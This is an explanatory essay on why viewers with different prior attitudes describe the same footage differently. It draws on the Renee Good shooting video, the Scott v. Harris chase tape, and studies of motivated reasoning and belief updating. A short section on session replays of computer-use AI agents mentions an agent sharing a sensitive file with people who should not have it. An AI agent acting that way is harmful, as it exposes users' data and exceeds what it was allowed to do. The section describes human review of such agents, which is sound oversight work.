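# How prior attitudes shape what viewers report seeing in the same video

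## What it means for two people to see the same video differently

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car on a residential street in Minneapolis, and bystanders filmed it. Kristi Noem, who then led the Department of Homeland Security, said the agent had fired "defensive shots", while the city's mayor, Jacob Frey, said after watching the video that the agent was "recklessly using power". Members of the public also took opposite sides, and pollsters and experimenters have since studied their disagreement.

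Psychologists have studied such disagreements since at least 1954, when Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril published a study of rival football fans watching film of the same game. In 2007 the justices of the US Supreme Court split over a police-chase video in Scott v. Harris. Practical interest grew after December 2014, when President Obama announced a programme to buy fifty thousand body cameras for police. Many supporters expected the cameras to end disputes about what had happened; Charles Ramsey, then Philadelphia's police commissioner, said that "when it's on tape, it's on tape". In *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (2016), Roseanna Sommers replied that footage can settle a dispute only if the people who review it agree on what it shows.

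When two viewers disagree about the same video, one explanation is prior attitude, meaning what each believed or felt before watching about the person, group, institution or system shown. To test that explanation, researchers first have to specify exactly where the viewers disagree.

### Five points at which two accounts can part

In FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video*, Seth Stoughton, a University of South Carolina law professor who studies policing, distinguished two ways viewers can disagree about the Good footage. They can disagree about the facts, such as whether the agent stood in front of the car or next to it. They can also agree about the facts but disagree about what follows, such as whether the agent was in danger or whether deadly force was appropriate. Both kinds of disagreement divide further, giving five steps between watching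 the video and reaching a verdict.

| Step | How two viewers of the Good footage might differ | How researchers get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | One watches the front wheels, the other the agent's hands | Eye tracking |
| Remembering | One recalls the car turning before the first shot, the other after it | Recall questions once the clip has ended |
| Describing | One writes that the car "hit" the agent, the other that it "passed" him | Written accounts and factual questions |
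| Judging conduct | One thinks the agent's fear was reasonable, the other does not | Questions about fairness or justification |
| Giving a verdict | One would prosecute the agent, the other would clear him | Questions about blame and punishment |

Where viewers look matters because the event lasts less than five seconds. In that time the car reverses and then pulls forward, and the agent near its front end takes out his gun and shoots as he steps sideways. A viewer who follows one of these movements closely will miss detail in another.

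Psychologists have long argued about whether beliefs and wishes can change vision more directly than this. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting such effects, and argued that none gives compelling evidence for them. On their view, attending to a different part of a scene changes the input to the visual system, much as closing your eyes does, but not how that system works. Other reviewers of the same literature hold that direct effects are well established. Both sides accept that attention changes what people see, so looking belongs on the list whoever is right. The debate also matters less for disputes about video than it might seem, since two viewers whose eyes deliver the same picture of the car can still differ at any of the four later steps.

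Viewers usually describe a clip after it has ended, so they rely on memory. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, explained in Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* that people construct a memory when they retrieve it rather than replaying a recording. Miko Wilford of Iowa State University added that people are very bad at recalling where a piece of information came from. In Good's case, for example, President Trump wrote soon after the shooting that she "ran over" the agent. The closer bystander video shows that she did not, though it leaves unclear whether the car struck him. Someone who read the post and then watched a clip might later remember seeing her run over the agent. Jones et al. (2018) warn that people's goals, experiences and emotions can distort what they take in and recall from a recording of a police encounter, just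 as they can at the scene.

Viewers also choose the words they use to describe what they see. Firestone and Scholl mention that German speakers call the middle lamp of a traffic light yellow and Dutch speakers call it orange, which need not mean that the lamp looks different to them. Political descriptions can differ in a similar way. In *Minneapolis shooting*, a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished, a Homeland Security spokesperson calls Good's car a "weaponised vehicle", while the mayor and local activists describe it as a Honda Pilot, a family SUV.

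To judge conduct, a viewer has to apply a standard to the description. Rachel Harmon, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explained that American police officers can generally use deadly force when they feel threatened with death or serious injury, so much depends on what the agent perceived, which no camera records. John Black, a former police officer who testifies as an expert witness, told FactCheck.org that viewers know how the encounter ended, which the people in it did not, so they tend to judge the outcome when they mean to judge the decision.

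Some people reach a verdict from footage almost at once. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the killing of Renee Good murder and said he had concluded this "just in watching that video". Others are more hesitant. PBS reported that Tom Homan, the White House border czar, who supports immigration enforcement, was cautious when a television anchor showed him the bystander footage that same night. The official verdicts have hardly changed since. Good's relatives filed two federal lawsuits on 1 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Family of Renee Good sues US government over fatal ICE shooting* (2026), they allege that the car was turning away from the agent when he fired, while federal officials say that he acted in self-defence.

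The five steps need not happen in the order shown in the table. A viewer may decide on a verdict first and then choose a description that fits it, and the resulting account will look the same as one that began with careful watching. A researcher who asks only "Who was to blame?" therefore learns very little about where the disagreement started.

### Factual and evaluative items

Researchers separate the steps partly by asking viewers different kinds of questions. Factual items cover what happened on screen, while evaluative items cover fairness, blame or justification.

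Sommers analysed a survey with both factual and evaluative items. In it, 1,361 people in fifteen American cities watched three clips from police in-car cameras, each showing officers trying to arrest someone. For one factual item, they rated their agreement with the statement "The officer displayed or used a weapon". For an evaluative item, they judged whether the officer had treated the citizen fairly. Sommers put whether the officer deserved punishment in a separate category, global judgements, which corresponds to the verdict in the table above.

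A factual item has, at least in principle, a right answer. If two people disagree about whether the officer drew a weapon, one of them is wrong, or the picture is too poor to tell. If they disagree about whether the officer acted fairly, they may simply hold different views about how police should behave, without either having misread the video. Many people assume that bias can affect opinions but not observations, and Sommers isolated the factual items to test whether observations are open to bias too.

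Sommers also conceded that the line can be blurry. Another of her factual items reads "The citizen complied with the police officer's requests", and viewers have to decide what counts as complying (does it include complying slowly, or while swearing?) before they answer. She combined the factual ratings into one score, with higher scores more favourable to the police. This score is useful for comparing groups of viewers, but it doesn't show which details they disagree about. Ratings of agreement also mix what people think happened with how sure they are of it.

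### Why the recording must be identical

Suppose supporters of ICE had watched only the distant clip that President Trump posted, and its critics only the closer one. Their accounts would probably differ, and nobody could tell whether attitude or camera position was the cause. Something like this may explain part of the real disagreement, because the public could choose among several recordings, including one that surfaced on 9 January and appeared to come from the agent's own phone.

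When researchers show different materials to different groups, any difference in the materials could explain the result. Firestone and Scholl list this among six common faults in experiments on perception. The problem applies to police video. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* reports that viewers can attribute less intent to an officer when they watch an incident through the officer's body camera rather than a dashboard camera, in part because the body camera hardly shows the officer. Playback speed and camera shake also matter. A proper comparison therefore shows every viewer the same recording, with the same length, speed, sound and captions, so that only the viewers differ.

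### Measured and assigned attitudes

The attitude has to be in place before the viewing, or the study may confuse cause and effect. A person who has just watched an officer shove someone may report liking the police less, and a researcher who asks about attitudes only then could mistake this effect of the video for a cause of how the person interpreted it. But asking about the police beforehand may remind viewers which side they are on. The team that ran the survey Sommers used therefore randomly assigned participants to answer the attitude questions before or after the videos, so that the researchers could compare the two orders.

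Those questions are an example of a measured attitude. Participants rated seven statements, such as "You generally like the police officers who work in your neighborhood", and Sommers averaged the ratings into one score for identification with the police, which is how much a person feels similar to police officers and respected by them. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, was 0.86 out of a possible 1, which suggests that the seven statements measure one underlying attitude.

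When researchers only measure viewers' attitudes toward the police, they can conclude that people with different attitudes describe the footage differently, but not that the attitudes cause the difference. People who identify strongly with the police may also be older, live on safer streets, or know more about how arrests work, and any of these could explain why their descriptions differ. Statistical adjustment helps only with the traits that researchers recorded.

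Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers can't assign people a lifelong attitude to the police, but they can assign a belief about a particular recording. In a label-switch experiment, everyone watches the same recording, but researchers tell different groups different things about who or what it shows. Because the groups are assigned at random, they should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a reliable difference between their accounts can be attributed to the label.

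*Carry-over effects of priming viewers with pro and anti-establishment messages* describes a related design. Its 239 participants first gave their opinions on a suspect's guilt in an Israeli murder case and on the conduct of the police, prosecutors and courts. They then watched the same re-enactment video with narration favouring the defence, narration favouring the prosecution, or no narration. The researchers compared the groups' initial opinions to check that they started out alike. Narration is a less precise manipulation than a label because it runs alongside the pictures and can steer viewers towards particular moments. It may therefore change where they look as well as what they believe.

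An attitude assigned by having participants read a sentence two minutes earlier is a weak substitute for years of loyalty or resentment, so a study that finds an effect of the sentence has not shown how large an effect the loyalty has. Some researchers therefore measure existing attitudes and also randomly assign information. In the survey Sommers used, the original team measured participants' attitudes and gave them randomly chosen descriptions of what had led to each stop. This design can show whether the same information moves people with opposite attitudes in the same direction.

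### Sincere bias and answers for show

None of these designs alone shows whether viewers believe what they report. Motivated reasoning means processing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. Sommers quotes the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who explains that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational and search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, but don't realise that the search has turned up only part of what they know. Stoughton gave the example of a progressive Democrat who opposes immigration enforcement and a Trump supporter who backs it, each with a motive to see the Good shooting in their own way. *In the Eyes of the Law* (Granot, Balcetis and colleagues, 2018) concludes that people are largely unaware of such biases when they process video evidence.

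Expressive responding means giving the answer that signals loyalty to one's side, whatever one believes one saw. A firm supporter of the police might notice the weapon and still deny it on the questionnaire, because agreeing feels like helping the other side. Motivated reasoning can produce the same answer, but in that case the viewer is mistaken about the video. Firestone and Scholl discuss a related problem, response bias, in which participants adjust their answers to what they think the experiment is about. They recommend asking participants afterwards what they thought its purpose was and what strategy they used. This should catch participants who were trying to please the researcher, but it is less likely to catch those making a political point, who have every reason to keep making it.

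### Recordings of AI agents

The same distinctions apply to a newer kind of recording, the session replay, which is kept so that a person can check what a computer-use agent saw and did. A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Microsoft's version, offered in Copilot Studio, selects buttons, opens menus and types into fields on websites and in desktop programs, for jobs such as data entry and invoice processing.

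People review these recordings because an agent can make an error that may not show in the finished task. It can use the wrong input, overlook a constraint or, in an example from *AgentHorizon* (2026), share a sensitive file with people who should not have it. Companies also want to find the step where a run went wrong and, as Microsoft says of its own product, to keep a record for auditors.

A replay of an agent's session differs from a film of a street in ways that matter when comparing reviewers. Microsoft describes its session replay as a series of screenshots with navigation controls, so anything that happened between two screenshots is missing. The accompanying transcript shows the agent's reasoning messages beside the screenshots, a little like a video narrated by the agent. Administrators can also choose to store the detailed log without screenshots. Two reviewers are looking at the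 same evidence only if they have the same screenshots, log entries and reasoning messages.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes recordings of these agents as long, visually rich and ambiguous. Deciding whether an agent succeeded can involve both factual and evaluative judgements. "The agent sent the file to the address in the instructions" is a factual judgement, while "The agent should have stopped to ask before sending it" is an evaluative one that reviewers may disagree on even if they agree on every screenshot. The prior attitude here is the reviewer's trust or distrust of the agent. Researchers can measure it with a questionnaire before the replay, or assign it by giving two groups the same replay but different accounts of how reliable the system has been.

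## Why a prior attitude could change the account: motives and ordinary updating

A supporter and a critic of ICE may give different accounts of the Good footage because they want different things to be true, because they had learned different things about the police or protesters before watching, or both. Psychologists have several theories about the role of these wishes. Researchers who emphasize prior experience use probability theory to show that two viewers with no such wishes can disagree more after watching than before.

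### How a wish could change what people report

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes people who want an accurate answer, whatever it is, from people who want a particular one. Wanting a particular answer makes their memory search one-sided. For instance, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their successes than their failures. Similarly, a viewer who wants the ICE agent cleared might think of past cases of drivers running down officers, while a viewer who wants him prosecuted might think of officers firing at cars that were leaving.

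She also argued that this process has a limit, because people give up a conclusion when they can't justify it in terms that a neutral observer might accept. A recording can make some conclusions very hard to justify. A viewer would struggle to deny that an officer fired if the muzzle flash fills the frame. Viewers have far more room to argue over whether an officer who steps sideways is dodging a car or moving to get a clear shot.

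This leaves open why someone would care about the conduct of two strangers. *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (Kahan, Hoffman and Braman, 2009), which surveyed viewers of the chase video in Scott v. Harris, draws on theories that supply a motive. One is identity-protective cognition, in which people want to belong to groups they depend on materially and emotionally. A person who rejects a factual belief common in her group risks falling out with her friends, or has to face the thought that people she admires are badly wrong. To avoid this, she gives more weight to information that supports the group's belief.

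Misreading a video of an arrest hundreds of miles away does a private citizen almost no harm, but telling her friends that the officer was right may harm her a good deal. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that Kahan later called it "expressively rational" to endorse a group's beliefs, because doing so confirms a person's place in the group. They add that the process can be conscious or unconscious, so it can overlap with expressive responding.

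The theory of cultural cognition links people's beliefs about danger to their values. The anthropologist Mary Douglas sorted people's ideas of a good society along two dimensions, group and grid. Group runs from individualism to putting the community's needs first, and grid runs from egalitarianism to support for clear ranks and authority. Kahan and colleagues argue that people want to think that behaviour they admire is harmless and behaviour they despise is dangerous. Individualists, who value markets, therefore discount claims that industry damages the environment, while egalitarians, who connect industry with inequality, readily accept them. A high-speed chase can provoke similar feelings. Someone who respects authority may fear a driver who defies it, and so see reckless driving, while someone who resents abuses of police power may think the pursuit created the danger.

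People generally blame someone only if they think that the person chose to act and that the act caused harm. According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, they are quicker to perceive choice, causation and harm when they already disapprove of how the person lives. Suppose a man's arm jerks while two officers handcuff him. A viewer who has just heard that he sells drugs may see him pull away on purpose, while one who has heard that he coaches a children's football team may see a flinch.

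One viewer could fit all of these theories, but the theories differ in what should weaken the bias. If belonging is the motive, a viewer should become fairer when her friends disagree among themselves. If the motive is disapproval of one man, her friends' opinions should matter much less, and learning something good about him should matter more.

### Why each side thinks the other is dishonest

Kahan and colleagues add that people are good at noticing this kind of bias in others but poor at noticing it in themselves. They cite 1995 research on naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is, unaffected by one's own opinions. Someone who holds that belief will expect any fair person who watches the same clip to agree, and will conclude that a viewer who disagrees hasn't watched properly, is too biased to see what the clip shows, or is lying.

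Psychologists call the failure to notice one's own bias the bias blind spot. If Kunda is right, examining one's own reasoning more closely does little to correct it, because a viewer finds the justification she has built but not the memories she passed over. Video may make this worse than testimony does. People who disagree about a witness can suppose that the other side trusted the wrong person, but two people who watched the same clip each believe they saw the event themselves, so each is likely to be overconfident about the facts and to feel some contempt for anyone who disputes them.

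### How two unbiased viewers can move further apart

Kunda recounts that psychologists in the 1970s argued that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without motives. People might reach convenient conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. For example, a viewer who has known many careful officers has reason to expect that an officer on film had good cause to act, whether or not she wants that to be true.

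Suppose one viewer starts 90% sure that the person filmed acted properly, and another starts 40% sure. Both watch the same clip and agree that what it shows is twice as likely if the person acted improperly. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, each viewer should halve their odds that the person acted properly.

- The first viewer's 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Halving gives 9 to 2, which is 82%.
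- The second viewer's 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Halving gives 2 to 6, which is 25%.

Both viewers have lost confidence in the person, yet the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57. Neither of them is biased. The gap grows because the same proportional change in odds moves a percentage less when it is near 100. In odds, the first viewer is 13.5 times as confident as the second both before and after the clip. A pollster who looked only at the percentages might conclude that the video had polarised its audience.

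Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this parallel updating, because both people move in the same direction. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they can only move in parallel, whatever they believed beforehand. They can rationally move in opposite directions if they disagree about another fact that affects what the evidence means. In one example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white has the stronger position. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who has the white pieces.

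Something similar can happen with a video of a man running from an officer. Kahan and colleagues point out that groups differ in their beliefs about how often people have innocent reasons for avoiding the police. Suppose the 90% viewer has rarely known an innocent person to run. She thinks the man's flight is twice as likely if the officer acted properly, so she moves up to 95%. The 40% viewer has neighbours who run because officers have roughed them up before. He thinks the flight is twice as likely if the officer did not act properly, so he moves down to 25%. The two viewers agree about what every frame shows, but their estimates are now 70 points apart.

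One of the viewers may be badly wrong about why people run. But any error lies in what that viewer believed beforehand, so replaying the clip won't correct it, though reliable information about why people in that neighbourhood run might.

### Storing an unclear clip as clear evidence

Two viewers who interpret each new clip in the same way should eventually agree, because enough evidence outweighs any difference in their starting beliefs. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, offer a reason why people who see the same evidence may never agree. In their model, a person who meets an ambiguous signal immediately uses her existing beliefs to decide what it probably meant, and then remembers only that interpretation. When she forms an overall view, she counts the signal as clear evidence, so her prior has influenced the result twice.

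Suppose the two viewers watch three clips that are uninformative, perhaps because an officer's back blocks the view. If they recognised this, they would stay at 90% and 40%. In the model, the first viewer instead decides that each clip probably shows proper conduct and stores it as 2:1 evidence in favour, so her odds rise from 9:1 to 72:1, or about 99%. The second viewer decides that each clip probably shows improper conduct and stores it as 2:1 evidence against, so his odds fall from 2:3 to 2:24, or about 8%.

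The table compares these viewers with a pair who start from the same beliefs and watch informative clips, each twice as likely if the person acted improperly as if they acted properly.

| Clips watched | Informative clips: the two viewers | Gap in points | Uninformative clips: the two viewers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 40% | 50 | 90% and 40% | 50 |
| 1 | 82% and 25% | 57 | 95% and 25% | 70 |
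| 2 | 69% and 14% | 55 | 97% and 14% | 83 |
| 3 | 53% and 8% | 45 | 99% and 8% | 91 |
| 4 | 36% and 4% | 32 | 99% and 4% | 95 |

The gap grows once and then closes if the clips are informative, but it keeps growing if they are not. The doubtful viewer's figures are the same in both cases, so anyone who followed only him could not tell whether he was learning from real evidence or repeatedly counting his own suspicion as evidence.

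In an example from Fryer and colleagues, half the signals are ambiguous and the clear ones are right two times in three. Two people start out 75% and 25% confident in the correct answer and see the same seven signals. Three of the four clear signals support that answer, yet the first person ends at 99% and the second at 14%. Such disagreement can become permanent once more than a quarter of the signals are ambiguous. A person convinced of the wrong answer counts every ambiguous signal in its favour, along with the third of the clear signals that mislead. When a quarter are ambiguous, that is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3), or exactly half of the evidence she remembers. With any more ambiguity, most of the evidence she remembers supports the mistake.

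Going with the likelier reading of a clip is close to the best a viewer can do when she has to act on it immediately. Harm comes when she later reuses those quick readings as if they were evidence.

To test the model, Fryer and colleagues recruited 608 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read six research summaries on climate change and six on the death penalty, and rated what each one showed. Their ratings partly followed their earlier beliefs, with a substantial difference of 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite extremes. The evidence that beliefs then moved further apart was weaker. Beliefs did so on climate change but not on the death penalty, and 46% of participants ended up with a more extreme position on at least one topic. Contrary to the model, the strength of people's beliefs affected how they rated summaries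 that supported those beliefs, but had little detectable effect on how they rated summaries that contradicted them.

### Experiments with mixed evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their own side at face value and look for flaws in evidence against it, which they called biased assimilation. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, they selected 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. All 48 read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. By the end, supporters said they had become more in favour of the death penalty, and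 opponents said they had become more opposed to it.

After reading only the bare result of each study, both groups of students reported moving in the direction of that result. They diverged after reading about the methods and the criticisms, which gave them something to argue with. This fits two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for objections, and so judged those arguments weaker. A viewer who can pause and replay a clip may do the same, replaying a shot that troubles her but not one she welcomes.

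Jern and colleagues offer an explanation of the 1979 result that doesn't require motivated reasoning. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty assumes that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most of them doubt it deters crime. She would expect a study to find no deterrence whether or not the death penalty deters, so she would learn little from one that did. A study that found deterrence would surprise her, so she would give it more weight. After reading one of each, she has good reason to be more confident in her view. An opponent who assumes that most researchers believe in deterrence can reason in the same way to the opposite conclusion.

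Later work has supported biased assimilation much better than polarisation. The students in the 1979 study estimated how far their own views had moved, and no comparison group read something else. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that polarisation after mixed evidence does occur, but infrequently. They also pointed out that some apparent cases involve people who move from neutral to a moderate position rather than to an extreme one.

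Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment with lightly updated materials and randomly assigned people to different pairs of reports. There were 686 participants, according to the *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Among people who read one report on each side and then estimated how their own views had changed, supporters and opponents both said they had become firmer, as in 1979. But when the randomly assigned groups were compared, people who read two reports in favour of deterrence believed in it more than people who read two reports against, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the difference was nearly the same among supporters and opponents. The same paper also describes experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, and across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects ran in the direction of the information. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*,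 tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no factual correction that made people more convinced of the mistake.

People judge evidence partly by whether it suits them, but on average they still change their views in the direction it supports. These experiments mostly used written material, and a filmed killing may provoke stronger loyalties than a table of murder rates. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that people's views might move further apart in bitter disputes, where the sides routinely insult each other.

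### Telling the explanations apart

Wishes and experience can produce the same disagreement, so researchers need cases where the two should produce different results. Factual questions are most useful when the footage is clear. Suppose two viewers start out 90% and 40% sure that an officer kept his gun holstered, then watch a sharp clip that is a hundred times as likely if he drew it. Ordinary updating lowers their confidence to about 8% and 1%. If supporters and critics of the police still disagree widely about the gun, different expectations are a poor explanation, and the researcher has to ask what they looked at, what they remembered and what they were willing to admit. Evaluative questions can't test this as sharply. Blurred footage also weakens the test, since a viewer who can't see the gun can reasonably rely on what officers usually do.

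Another way to deal with differences in experience is to assign loyalties at random, which should make the groups' past experiences alike on average. But most ways of assigning a loyalty also pass on information. Telling one group that the man in the clip is a convicted robber may make them dislike him, but it also gives them some reason to expect violence from him. Asking viewers to prepare one party's case would give them a stake without giving them new facts. A researcher could test Alicke's model by telling one group something discreditable but irrelevant to the event, such as that the man had an affair, and checking whether they become more likely to say that he struck first.

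Rewards for accurate answers should narrow the gap if some viewers have been answering for show. Viewers who already give their honest best guess have no reason to change their answers. The effect on motivated reasoning may depend on when viewers learn of the reward. Kunda describes experiments, one using a simulated murder trial, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock told participants they would have to justify their judgements to others. Participants were less biased if they heard this before seeing the evidence, but not if they heard it afterwards. A researcher who announces the reward only after the clip will therefore mostly detect answers for show, while one who announces it beforehand may also change how people watch.

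If viewers' reports still differ when they are paid to be accurate, the gap is harder to interpret. The viewers may be updating honestly, or they may be biased and not know how to do better. Kunda notes that some errors, including hindsight bias, have persisted even when researchers urged or paid people to be accurate.

Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can rule out Bayesian updating, because a critic can always imagine some elaborate prior that would make the participants' answers reasonable. Researchers can at least check whether people held that prior. If viewers disagree about a gun that is plainly visible, the critic might suppose that half of them suspected the footage was fake, and researchers could ask them about this in a questionnaire.

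## The police-chase video in Scott v. Harris

Most of the experiments described so far used written evidence. Kahan and colleagues instead used the police-chase video from *Scott v. Harris* because eight US Supreme Court justices had said that no reasonable jury could believe the losing side's account of the chase.

### The chase and the lawsuit

Just before 11 p.m. on 29 March 2001, a deputy in Coweta County, Georgia, clocked Victor Harris, 19, driving 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. The deputy switched on his flashing lights, and Harris sped away. Several officers chased him, mostly along two-lane roads, at more than 85 miles per hour. One of them, Deputy Timothy Scott, had heard about the pursuit on his radio and joined it without knowing why the others wanted to stop Harris. Police cars nearly boxed Harris in at the car park of a closed shopping centre, but he escaped, hitting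 Scott's car, and returned to the highway. Scott then took over as the lead pursuer.

According to the majority opinion in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), Scott decided to end the chase after six minutes and nearly ten miles. He asked permission to use a manoeuvre that makes a fleeing car spin to a stop, and his supervisor told him to "take him out". Scott then judged that the cars were going too fast for the manoeuvre, so he rammed the back of Harris's car instead. The car ran down an embankment and overturned, leaving Harris paralysed from the neck down.

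Harris sued, arguing that Scott had used excessive force in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Scott asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters to the outcome, and normally has to accept the other side's version of disputed facts. Two lower courts denied his request. Accepting Harris's version, the federal appeals court described a driver who kept control of his car, slowed for turns and usually signalled, on mostly empty roads. It concluded that a jury could reasonably find the ramming excessive.

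Cameras in the police cars had recorded the chase, and several justices had already made up their minds about the tape when they heard the case in February 2007. Stephen Breyer told Harris's lawyer that he had sided with Harris after reading the lower court's opinion, but not after watching the video. Two months later the Court ruled 8–1 for Scott.

### Two readings of the same tape

Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that judges need not accept a party's version of events if the record "blatantly contradicted" it, so that no reasonable jury could believe it. He thought the tape blatantly contradicted Harris's claim that he had driven safely. Having decided that Harris was dangerous, Scalia weighed the risk to him against the risk to everyone else, and counted it against Harris that he had chosen to flee. He also rejected the argument that the police should have given up the chase, because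 Harris might not have believed they had stopped, and because more people would drive recklessly to escape if the police had to let reckless drivers go.

John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought that the tape confirmed the lower courts' account.

| On the tape | Scalia's reading | Stevens's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars are on the shoulder | Harris forced them there | Their drivers had heard the sirens or seen the police lights, as they would with an ambulance |
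| Harris overtakes | He swerves around more than a dozen cars and crosses the double yellow line | He moves into the opposite lane no more than five times, usually signals, and never meets an oncoming car there |
| Harris reaches traffic lights | He runs several red lights | There are only two sets, their colour is hard to make out as he passes, and the other cars are standing still |
| The chase as a whole | A frightening Hollywood-style car chase | No "close calls" |

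Some of these disagreements are about what happened, such as the number of red lights, and others are about causes. Both men saw cars on the shoulder but disagreed about why they were there, which the video alone may not show. Scalia also conceded that Harris wasn't threatening any other car or pedestrian when Scott rammed him.

Stevens, who was 87, suggested in a footnote that his colleagues saw more danger than he did because they had been frightened by a few flashes on the tape, which were only headlights. He added that people who had learned to drive on two-lane roads, where passing in the face of oncoming traffic was routine, might have watched more calmly. The law professor Orin Kerr quotes the footnote in *Scott v. Harris and Driving in the 1930s* (2007).

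Scalia replied that the Court was happy to let the tape "speak for itself", and the Court put it on its website. Kahan and colleagues pointed out that this could not settle the matter, because someone who watches the tape and agrees with Scalia learns only what she herself sees. The online copy was also in black and white, and the colour version shows that many of its indistinct flashes are road signs and the headlights of other cars.

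### How the survey worked

In autumn 2007, Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,350 adults drawn at random from an online panel of some 40,000 Americans. They asked respondents to imagine being jurors in a real lawsuit and gave them nine facts both sides agreed on. Respondents read how fast Harris had been going, that the police had checked his number plate and found no report that the car was stolen, and that officers had blocked some of the side roads. They also read that Scott knew the ramming could kill Harris, and that Harris was now paralysed.

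Respondents then watched about six minutes of colour footage with the police radio as its soundtrack. Two police cars had filmed the chase and swapped places partway through, so the researchers joined the parts that each camera recorded while its car was in front. They expected many people to drop out if they had to watch both tapes in full.

Afterwards, respondents answered five questions. They rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

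- Harris's driving put members of the public at great risk of death.
- Harris's driving put the police at serious risk of death.
- The chase wasn't worth the danger to the public, and the police should have tried to find and arrest Harris later.
- The danger Harris posed justified ending the chase in a way that put his own life in danger.

For the remaining question, respondents rated who was more at fault for the risk to the public, on a five-point scale from "the police were much more at fault" to "Harris was much more at fault".

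The survey company had measured the panel members' values several weeks earlier, so the video could not have influenced those answers. The survey used two sets of statements based on the group and grid dimensions of cultural cognition. One hierarchical statement was that many social problems come from the decline of the traditional family, and one individualist statement was that too many people expect society to do things for them. Kahan and colleagues predicted that respondents who were hierarchical and individualist would see the chase as the Court had, while egalitarian and communitarian respondents would be more sympathetic to Harris.

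### Who agreed with the Court

About 75% of viewers said the danger justified Scott's decision to ram Harris's car, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police, including 60% who thought he was much more at fault. Viewers were more divided over the chase itself, which 45% thought had not been worth the danger.

The averages for different groups nevertheless differed in the directions that Kahan and colleagues had predicted.

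| Statement (1–6 scale) | Black / white | Democrat / Republican | Egalitarian / hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 4.42 / 5.03 | 4.85 / 5.14 | 4.90 / 5.05 |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger | 3.87 / 3.04 | 3.55 / 2.70 | 3.52 / 2.84 |
| The danger justified Scott's decision | 3.51 / 4.55 | 4.07 / 4.82 | 4.14 / 4.73 |

In every column, the gap is smallest on the danger to the public, the statement closest to a question about what the tape shows. It is much larger on the two statements about what the police should have done. A gap between two averages doesn't mean the groups took opposite sides. Democrats on average agreed that Scott's decision was justified, though less firmly than Republicans, while Black respondents were almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. Only about 80 Black people took part, so their averages are less precise than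 the others.

The results gave little support to Stevens's theory about older drivers. Respondents over 53 rated the danger to the public at 4.84, almost the same as the 4.89 from those aged 18 to 36, though the older group had a lower opinion of the decision to chase.

### Four simulated jurors

Kahan and colleagues next ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. Being Black had the largest effect overall, and a hierarchical outlook predicted agreement with the Court on four of the five questions. Republicans and Democrats were 0.75 points apart on whether Scott's decision was justified, but party had almost no separate effect on that question.

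People's characteristics tend to go together. Someone with a strongly hierarchical outlook, for example, is also likely to be conservative and to vote Republican. A regression that estimates the effect of party while holding outlook and ideology constant leaves out whatever influence the three share. Kahan and colleagues wanted to know how people with a whole set of related characteristics would answer, so they simulated the answers with a program called Clarify. It uses the regression to predict answers for a chosen set of characteristics, and repeats this about a thousand times to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

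They simulated four jurors:

- **Ron** is a rich, white, very conservative Republican businessman from Arizona, with strongly hierarchical and individualist values.
- **Linda** is a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania on a modest salary, with strongly egalitarian and communitarian values.
- **Bernie** is a white, left-wing professor from Vermont and more egalitarian still.
- **Pat** is average in every respect, including sex and race.

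The table gives the predicted share of people like each of them who would agree with each statement, whether strongly, moderately or slightly.

| | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger | 24% | 44% | 73% | 77% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
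| The danger justified Scott's decision | 87% | 78% | 42% | 36% |

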